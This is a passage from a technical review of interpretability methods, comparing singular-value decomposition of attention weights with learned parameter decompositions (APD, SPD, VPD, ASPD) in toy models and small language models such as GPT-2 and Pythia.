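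This can't be the whole explanation, because the model without a head had the same reconstruction loss and arranged its features in opposite pairs. The difference is probably due to the ReLU, which removes negative interference in the reconstruction step but is absent from the attention score. If a feature of interest shared a dimension with a feature pointing the opposite way, that second feature would lower the score whenever it was present. Giving the feature of interest its own dimension avoids this error.

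It is unclear how much of this carries over to a language model, where many heads and MLPs read the same residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads that can each read up to 64 query directions, or 9,216 in total, from a stream of 768 dimensions, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. Each head needs only its own features to be perpendicular, but several heads may need different arrangements of the same features.

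Each pair also had a different target strength, so the experiments avoided ties between singular values. Small gaps are enough in this clean setting, since neighboring strengths in the 100-feature run differed by only 4% to 13%.

### Unevenly spread features

To measure how unevenly N features are spread over D dimensions, Franco and colleagues write

Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E)

and take the spectral norm of E, which is zero for an even spread. Theorem 2 limits the angle between features and singular vectors when this norm is small. If both sides of the head are equally uneven, the limit is informative only up to a norm of about 0.11. In GPT-2 small, with directions from sparse autoencoders standing in for the true features, they measured norms between 10 and 55.

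The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for GPT-2, so they tested large norms in the toy model. They fixed 20 features in 10 dimensions, with the eight features of interest at right angles to each other. They stretched the whole set along one random direction and trained only the head. Even at norms near the top of GPT-2's range, the mean cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75.

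That figure overstates the agreement because it uses the best match among ten singular vectors. A random direction in ten dimensions would score about 0.61 by the same measure. Several features can also share a best match. At a norm of 50, the roughly sevenfold stretch pulls most features toward one line, so one singular vector near that line could match many of them. Multiplying the singular vectors by Σ_X improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts, but the multiplication also pulls most vectors toward the stretched direction. A more convincing test would assign each feature its own singular vector in advance.

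### Rotary embeddings

Franco and colleagues also tried a version with rotary position embeddings, in which the head's QK matrix changes with the distance between tokens. The head had ten internal dimensions, grouped into five planes that rotate at different speeds, and the context was 16 tokens long. The target scores for three feature pairs didn't depend on distance, while the target for a fourth rose and fell with distance at exactly the speed of one plane.

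All four pairs matched singular vectors of M(0), the QK matrix at distance zero. The head placed the three pairs that didn't depend on distance in slowly rotating planes, and the fourth in the plane that rotated at the matching speed. So rotary embeddings don't necessarily prevent a match. But a single plane could reproduce the fourth target exactly, which is unusual. A head that attends to the previous token, for instance, would probably need to combine several planes.

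### More features than the head has dimensions

A head with five internal dimensions has at most five pairs of singular vectors. When Franco and colleagues gave such a head up to ten feature pairs to detect, the strongest feature pairs still matched one singular vector each, while the weakest all shared the one with the smallest singular value. A head with ten dimensions and up to 20 feature pairs behaved the same way.

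The head can't separate features that share a singular vector. If it should attend from A to a and from B to b, and both pairs use the same direction, it will also attend from A to b. The top singular vectors remain reliable here, but the last one represents a mixture of features.

The pairs may divide up so neatly only because some mattered more than others. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained heads on a task in which the parts of the input matter about equally. Each of 16 tokens carried a label and two hidden variables, and each variable was made up of several numbers. The head received a query with the same hidden variables as one of the tokens and had to retrieve that token's label. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, each number in the query interacted almost entirely with the corresponding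 number in the key. When it had too few, numbers from one variable interacted with numbers from the other. The maps that embedded the variables were also random and fixed, so training couldn't move the features to right angles with each other.

Lee and colleagues find variables by comparing queries and keys rather than by taking the SVD of the weights. To find the first variable, they pair each query q with two keys that have the same value of the second variable, only one of which matches the query on the first. They average the matrix qkᵀ over many matching pairs, do the same for the non-matching pairs, and subtract the second average from the first. This cancels the second variable's contribution, so the SVD of the difference gives the subspace for the first variable in the head's internal space.

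In one of these heads, swapping two keys' coordinates in the subspaces of both variables moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. Lee and colleagues also used the method to find subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. The method requires choosing which variable to look for in advance, and it doesn't recover the variables' dimensions correctly when the head has too few dimensions for both variables.

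### Testing a prediction in Pythia and GPT-2

Franco and colleagues test the idea indirectly in language models, where there are no known features to check against. If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of only a few features, then only a few of the score's terms σₖ(uₖ·r)(vₖ·s) should be large. They call this sparse attention decomposition. As in the circuit-tracing work, they apply it to a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

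They measure sparsity as

S = (mean of the terms' absolute values)² / (mean of their squares)

S is 1 if all the terms have the same size. For a head with 64 terms, S is 1/16 if four equal terms make up the whole score, and 1/64 if a single term does. In the toy model, S fell during training for token pairs that contained features of interest and stayed much higher for pairs without them. When only one feature pair was present, a single term accounted for almost the whole score by the end of training.

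The real model they used was Pythia-160M, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The prompt was an IOI sentence in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. They examined 12 heads that an earlier study had identified as part of the model's IOI circuit, and S fell during training much as it had in the toy model. By the end of training, one to four terms were usually enough to reach the full score, though some heads remained much less sparse than others.

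In GPT-2 small, they counted the terms needed on 128 IOI prompts, and the counts were again small for most heads. These counts have the same weakness as the earlier tracing rule, because cancellation between positive and negative terms can make them small. S avoids this problem by using absolute values, but they report S only for Pythia.

### The rotation control

A few large singular values could also produce a few large terms, whatever the singular vectors were. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors in Pythia's heads and kept the singular values. With the rotated vectors, S no longer fell during training.

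To see why rotation has this effect, suppose a query has components (3, 0) along two left singular vectors and a key has components (2, 0) along the matching right ones. If both singular values are 1, the two terms of the score are 6 and 0. If both sets of vectors rotate by 45 degrees, each term becomes 3. The score was concentrated in one term only because the tokens lined up with the original vectors. Pythia's sparsity therefore depends on how its singular vectors line up with real activations. Neither the readable word lists in GPT-2 nor their random-matrix control could establish that alignment.

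When the two sides rotate separately, or when the singular values differ, the rotation also changes the QK matrix and therefore the total score. A stricter control, similar to the one missing for GPT-2's word lists, would keep the matrix fixed and split the same score along rotated axes. If the SVD's terms were still sparser than those from most rotations, the evidence for its axes would be stronger.

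### Sparse scores without matching features

We would expect sparsity if singular vectors match features, but it can also occur when they don't. Suppose a head's QK matrix is the earlier w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, whose top singular vector lies halfway between two features 60° apart. If both the query and the key contain w₁, the score's two singular-vector terms are 1.125 and 0.125, so the score is sparse, with 90% of it coming from the top term. The terms are the same if both contain w₂, so the top term doesn't show which feature is present.

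This head would be poor at telling the features apart, because a query with w₁ and a key with w₂ still score 1.0, while a matching pair scores 1.25. But a real head may treat related features almost alike, as a head that attends to names might treat "Mary" and "John". Its leading singular vector could then represent what the features share.

Some results in GPT-2 fit this reading. Franco and Crovella took the 12 SVD terms that name mover head 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's representation lay in the subspace spanned by their right singular vectors. This measure clearly separated names from other words in the prompts. The result links a subspace to a recognizable property, but it doesn't show that any one of the 12 vectors represents a separate feature.

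ACC++, a later tracing method, gives some evidence about narrower signals. Franco and colleagues had a language model test descriptions of these signals, and its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2-2B. An earlier study of sparse autoencoder features reported 0.76, so the signals in GPT-2 small are nearly as easy to describe as learned features. However, a description of a mixture of features can also score well on this test if the features are related.

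The selection of heads also limits the conclusion. The researchers chose 12 of Pythia's 144 heads because they were already known to do something specific on this task. Heads with many functions, or heads that compare whole tokens, like GPT-2's duplicate token head 3.0, are less likely to have sparse scores.

### The directions and their ranking

The rotation control supports the SVD's directions, but the same experiment does not support ranking them by singular value. In Pythia, the largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term also depends on the two tokens.

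In the toy model, the ranking worked because all the features occurred equally often and varied in strength over the same range. A stronger target therefore required a larger singular value. Features in a language model can differ greatly in size, so a head may need only a small singular value to respond to a large feature. Alternatively, the directions with large singular values may be used for other kinds of text, and this prompt didn't activate them. A single prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

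In the toy heads with too many features, several features shared the direction with the smallest singular value. If Pythia's heads are similarly overloaded, some of the terms with small singular values that matter most on the IOI prompt may also represent mixtures of features. One could test this by collecting many token pairs on which such a term is large and checking whether they share one property or fall into unrelated groups.

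## Decompositions learned by ablation instead of the SVD

In the toy attention heads, several singular vectors could match features at once because training had made those features perpendicular. When features are not perpendicular, the parts that match them can't all be perpendicular either, and a matrix can be written as a sum of such parts in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition uses ablation to choose among them. It trains the parts so that, on any one input, ablating all but a few leaves the network's output unchanged.

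### How the training works

Like the SVD, current versions of the method write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, where each part reads along v_c and writes along u_c. The vectors need not be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the rank of W. Training repeats four steps:

1. A second, trained network predicts from the activations how important each part is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1.
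2. Each part gets a mask between its importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays whole, while a part with importance 0 can be anything from absent to fully present.
3. The original network runs again with the masked parts in place of its weights.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions to reduce the change in the output, the total importance, and the gap between W and the sum of the parts.

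The earlier cat-and-car matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If the parts are its two columns and the input is a cat, the output is (3, 4) for any mask on the car part, so that part's importance can fall to 0. If the parts are the two SVD terms and the second has mask m, the output for a cat is (1.5 + 1.5m, 4.5 − 0.5m), which is correct only at m = 1. Both SVD terms therefore need an importance of 1. The penalty on importance favors the columns if cats and cars rarely appear together.

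The masks vary because deleting all the unneeded parts at once is too easy a test. In an extreme example from Bushnaq and colleagues, a decomposition has one invented part for each training input, which produces the right output by itself, and a final part that makes everything sum to the original weights. This decomposition passes the test because one part is enough on every input, but it is only a lookup table and doesn't describe how the network works. It fails once some of the other parts stay on, because they interfere with the output.

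| | SVD of a matrix | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | Exactly W | Close to W, with a small remainder |
| Number of parts | At most the rank | Can exceed the rank |
| Directions | Perpendicular | Any |
| What it optimizes | Closeness to W for a given number of terms | Few parts needed per input |
| Effect of removing parts | Not considered | Unneeded parts must be removable in any combination |

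### Toy models with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each part was a full set of network weights. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate every part's effect on the output, kept the k parts with the largest estimates, and trained those to reproduce the output. It also penalized the singular values of each part's matrices to push the matrices toward low rank. APD therefore used singular values to measure how complicated a part was, but did not use singular vectors.

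The argument against using the SVD to find mechanisms is based on superposition, where a matrix can have more mechanisms than its rank, so the SVD has too few terms to give each mechanism its own. In the five-feature toy model, APD recovered all five columns of W. The learned parts had an average cosine of 0.998 with the true columns but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the average cosine was 0.996.

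A mechanism can also span several layers, and then the SVD of one matrix can't find all of it. Braun and colleagues tested this case by dividing the 50 neurons in their 100-function task between two layers. APD found parts that mostly computed one function each, using neurons from both layers, though more of the parts mixed two functions than in the one-layer version.

APD was impractical for larger networks because every part took as much memory as the whole network, and the method found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), from June 2025, replaced the gradient estimates with trained importance predictions and random masks. It also limited each part to rank one within one matrix, so a mechanism that spans layers is split into several parts that someone has to group afterwards. On the toy model of superposition, the cosines rose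 to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of correct.

SPD also passed a test that APD failed. The researchers inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature model. The network uses this whole matrix on nearly every input, although one could split it into five parts, one for each feature that passes through it. SPD split it into two rank-one parts, the fewest that can sum to a rank-two matrix, and still found the five columns of W.

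### A direct comparison with the SVD

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, compared SPD with an SVD baseline. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. In each sequence, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. This requires an induction head in the second layer, which relies on the first layer to mark the token that came after the special one.

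SPD reduced the query and key matrices of both layers, and the first layer's value matrix, to one part each. It left 11 parts in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. About five of those parts were active at a time.

For the baseline, Christensen and Smith took the SVD of every matrix. They then repeatedly deleted one matrix's smallest remaining term, each time choosing the matrix where the deletion affected the output least. SPD needed fewer parts than this baseline to match the original model's output.

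The result favors SPD, but the SVD baseline was weak because it could delete terms only in order of singular value and had to keep the same terms for every input. Merullo and colleagues had already found that ranking by singular value picks the wrong terms in GPT-2's inhibition heads. A fairer test would choose SVD terms separately for each input, using the same kind of trained importance predictions as SPD uses. SPD also matched the original model less closely inside the network than at its output. First-layer attention in the decomposed model differed noticeably from the original, with a KL divergence of 0.39, compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

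The larger experiments below use transcoders or other parameter decompositions as baselines, so they don't show how much better these methods do than the SVD on a language model.

### A language model with four layers

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, uses a harder ablation test. Besides applying random masks, it uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that damage the output most, and it trains the parts to withstand them. It also penalizes parts that many inputs need, because a single rank-one part can combine unrelated computations.

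VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were ever needed, with an average of 205 per token. SVDs of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 terms, since each matrix has a rank of at most 768. VPD found fewer useful parts in total than this, so the rank limit may not be the SVD's main weakness in this model, although some individual matrices may still have more useful parts than their rank.

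The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts present | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

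Removing the unneeded parts entirely does more damage than masking them at random, so together they still contribute something to the predictions.

Adversarial masks do much more harm. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40.2 after 320 steps, by which point the output was useless. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore destroys the model's predictions, so the decomposition doesn't strictly meet its own definition. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but don't know how much is enough. They argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference among otherwise inactive circuits.

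In one of their examples, the harder test detected the effect of removing some attention outputs, but the simpler test missed it. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 55% to a closing angle bracket. When the researchers removed the layer 1 attention outputs they had identified at the last token, the probability fell to 1.5%. They then repeated the removal in a pruned model that kept only the parts selected for this prediction. In the harder test, with adversarial masks on the other parts, the probability fell to 2.1%, close to the true effect. In the simpler test, with every mask set to its predicted importance, it stayed at nearly 100%.

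Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are wider substitute layers trained to reproduce an MLP's output with few active units. For the same number of active units, counted in any of three ways, replacing all four MLPs with VPD's parts raised the loss less than replacing them with transcoders. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When the researchers matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

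To measure interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a part was active and one "intruder" on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, if the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. VPD also used 6,500 to 7,000 parts whether it had half as many available or four times as many, while the number of transcoder units in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

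### Attention behavior shared between heads

Interpretability researchers usually decompose each attention head separately. VPD instead stacks the query matrices of all the heads in a layer into one matrix, and does the same for the keys. A part then has one read direction v and a separate write vector uʰ for each head h. Let x be the attending token's vector and y the vector of a token at distance Δ. Query part c and key part d together add

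(v_c·x) (u_cʰ · R(Δ)u_dʰ) (v_d·y)

to the score in head h, where R(Δ) is the rotation from the rotary position embeddings. The first and last factors are the same in every head, while the middle factor depends on the head and the distance.

In layer 1, head 1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads also attend to that token substantially. The query part and the key part with the largest weights in this layer are also the ones needed most often, on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is largest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

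Suppose both readings, v_c·x and v_d·y, are the same for every token. Without the rotation, the softmax would cancel this pair's contribution. With it, the preference for recent tokens comes entirely from how the middle factor changes with distance, which the SVD of the usual QK matrix at distance zero can't show.

Nearly every query and key part in the layer has some weight in all six heads, but this is only weak evidence that the heads share a computation. The ablation is more convincing because removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query part had no clear effect. The heads seem to copy information from largely separate subspaces, so they may be dividing up the previous token's content, though this pattern was barely stronger than chance.

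The same query part also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, together with a key part that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. They do this in most heads and often at longer distances. The key part is needed on only 16% of tokens.

VPD decomposes W_Q and W_K separately, but its result hardly depends on a head's internal coordinates, unlike the results of separate SVDs. Changing those coordinates applies the same transformation to all of a matrix's write vectors within a head, so the read directions and the effect of every ablation stay the same. Of VPD's objectives, only the penalty on the difference between W and the sum of the parts depends on the coordinates.

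### Editing one part by hand

Someone who knows what a part does can change the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in layer 2's MLP output matrix that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They kept the part's read direction v and replaced its write vector u:

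W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is the unit vector that raises the logit of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. αô has a minus sign in front of it because v·x is negative on emoticons. As with singular vectors, the researchers needed data to find the right sign.

The manual edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples caused fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in other text. For the fine-tuning, the researchers trained low-rank updates to the same matrix to predict "o" after the chosen characters and leave other predictions unchanged. With only ten examples, these updates caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because the model had parts devoted to emoticons, so the edit's success shows that such edits are possible but not how often they would work.

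### Tying the parts to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix has many decompositions and the weights alone don't show which of them the model uses on real text. VPD does use text, but it evaluates the parts mainly by the model's final output, and in a deep network that signal has to pass through many later layers. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses the activations around the matrix instead.

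In ASPD, an encoder turns the residual stream into a long list of features, of which about 32 are active on an average token. Feature c has its own part u_c v_cᵀ, which is present whenever the feature is active and absent otherwise. Training has two goals. The features have to reconstruct the residual stream, and the active parts have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

Σ u_c(v_c·x) ≈ Wx, summed over the active features

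Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The table gives intruder scores, for which chance is 0.20. The "local" version of VPD also trains on the matrix's own output.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
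| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, local | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On Gemma, VPD's parts scored no better than chance on interpretability, and any two of them tended to be active on many of the same tokens. Their average overlap was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's interpretability score to 0.53 on GPT-2 but only to 0.22 on Gemma.

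Cao and colleagues obtained these VPD results by rerunning the method on single matrices, whereas the original study decomposed a whole model at once and obtained interpretable parts. VPD didn't carry over to larger models in the reruns, though better tuning might still help.

ASPD also drops VPD's requirements that the parts sum to W and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Its parts therefore describe what the matrix does to typical activations and may not be pieces of the matrix. Adding either requirement to the transcoder made its parts harder to interpret. On Qwen, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the sum requirement and to 0.22 with the ablation requirement. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation requirement could be valuable, but they leave adapting it to ASPD for later.

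They tested causal effects by choosing a feature from a separately trained sparse autoencoder, subtracting from W the ASPD parts that most affected that feature, and measuring which features changed. On Qwen, only 5.3% of the change fell on the chosen feature, though this was 6.7 times the share when they removed random parts. The transcoder reached a similar 5.0%, and VPD did no better than random.

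### ASPD on the IOI circuit

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. They measured the connection between a part that writes and a part that reads by multiplying the overlap of their directions by how strongly the first writes when the second is active. The Composition Score, in contrast, uses only the weights.

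In duplicate token head 3.0, they found a part associated with repeated names. This part and another from induction head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to the parts that inhibition head 8.6 uses to copy information about names. Removing one query part and one key part from head 8.6's weights greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Parts that head 8.6 uses to write its output fed into the name mover heads.

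The reconstruction matches what researchers already knew about the circuit, though the training used no circuit labels. But Merullo and colleagues had already used two SVD terms to find the link from head 3.0 to the inhibition heads, so recovering it doesn't show that ASPD's parts are better than singular vectors. Some of ASPD's parts were also coarser than expected. For example, head 5.5 had a part for "a token that follows a name", while the task would require "the token after John". Several other parts remained only partly understood.

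### Cost, training choices and the search for one true answer

All of these methods require far more computation than the SVD, which needs no text and takes seconds on a matrix of this size. VPD needs a second network to predict importance, and every training step includes a search for harmful masks. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on two billion tokens, even when it covered only one matrix.

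The choice of text also affects the parts. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little text, most of the network's weights are unneeded, and training can build new mechanisms out of them. For example, a few parts in the last layer could produce the right answer on their own. They reduced this risk by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time. They then found parts in the first MLP that were specific to each athlete. Removing one athlete's parts lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other's.

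The choice of objective can change how many parts an MLP output matrix is split into. In the one-layer network that computes 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 parts, nearly all of which were needed on every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* interprets these as a single mechanism of rank 50 and attributes APD's 100-part split to a poor choice of k. But SPD also split the matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty on importance was raised, though it then matched the original output less closely. If 50 parts are always active together, their individual directions are as arbitrary as singular vectors with equal singular values.

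Bhagat and colleagues' findings put this network's true mechanisms in doubt, so it is hard to say which answer is right. Real language models have no known mechanisms to check a decomposition against, and there may be no single true set. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a part is. Rank is an imperfect substitute, and some of VPD's rank-one parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the part's reading was strongly positive or strongly negative.

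Measuring simplicity by rank also favors mechanisms that fit in one layer. Braun and colleagues point out that if two networks did essentially the same computation, one within a layer and the other across several, the second would count as more complicated. These methods therefore still share the SVD's limitation of depending on single matrices, though to a lesser degree.
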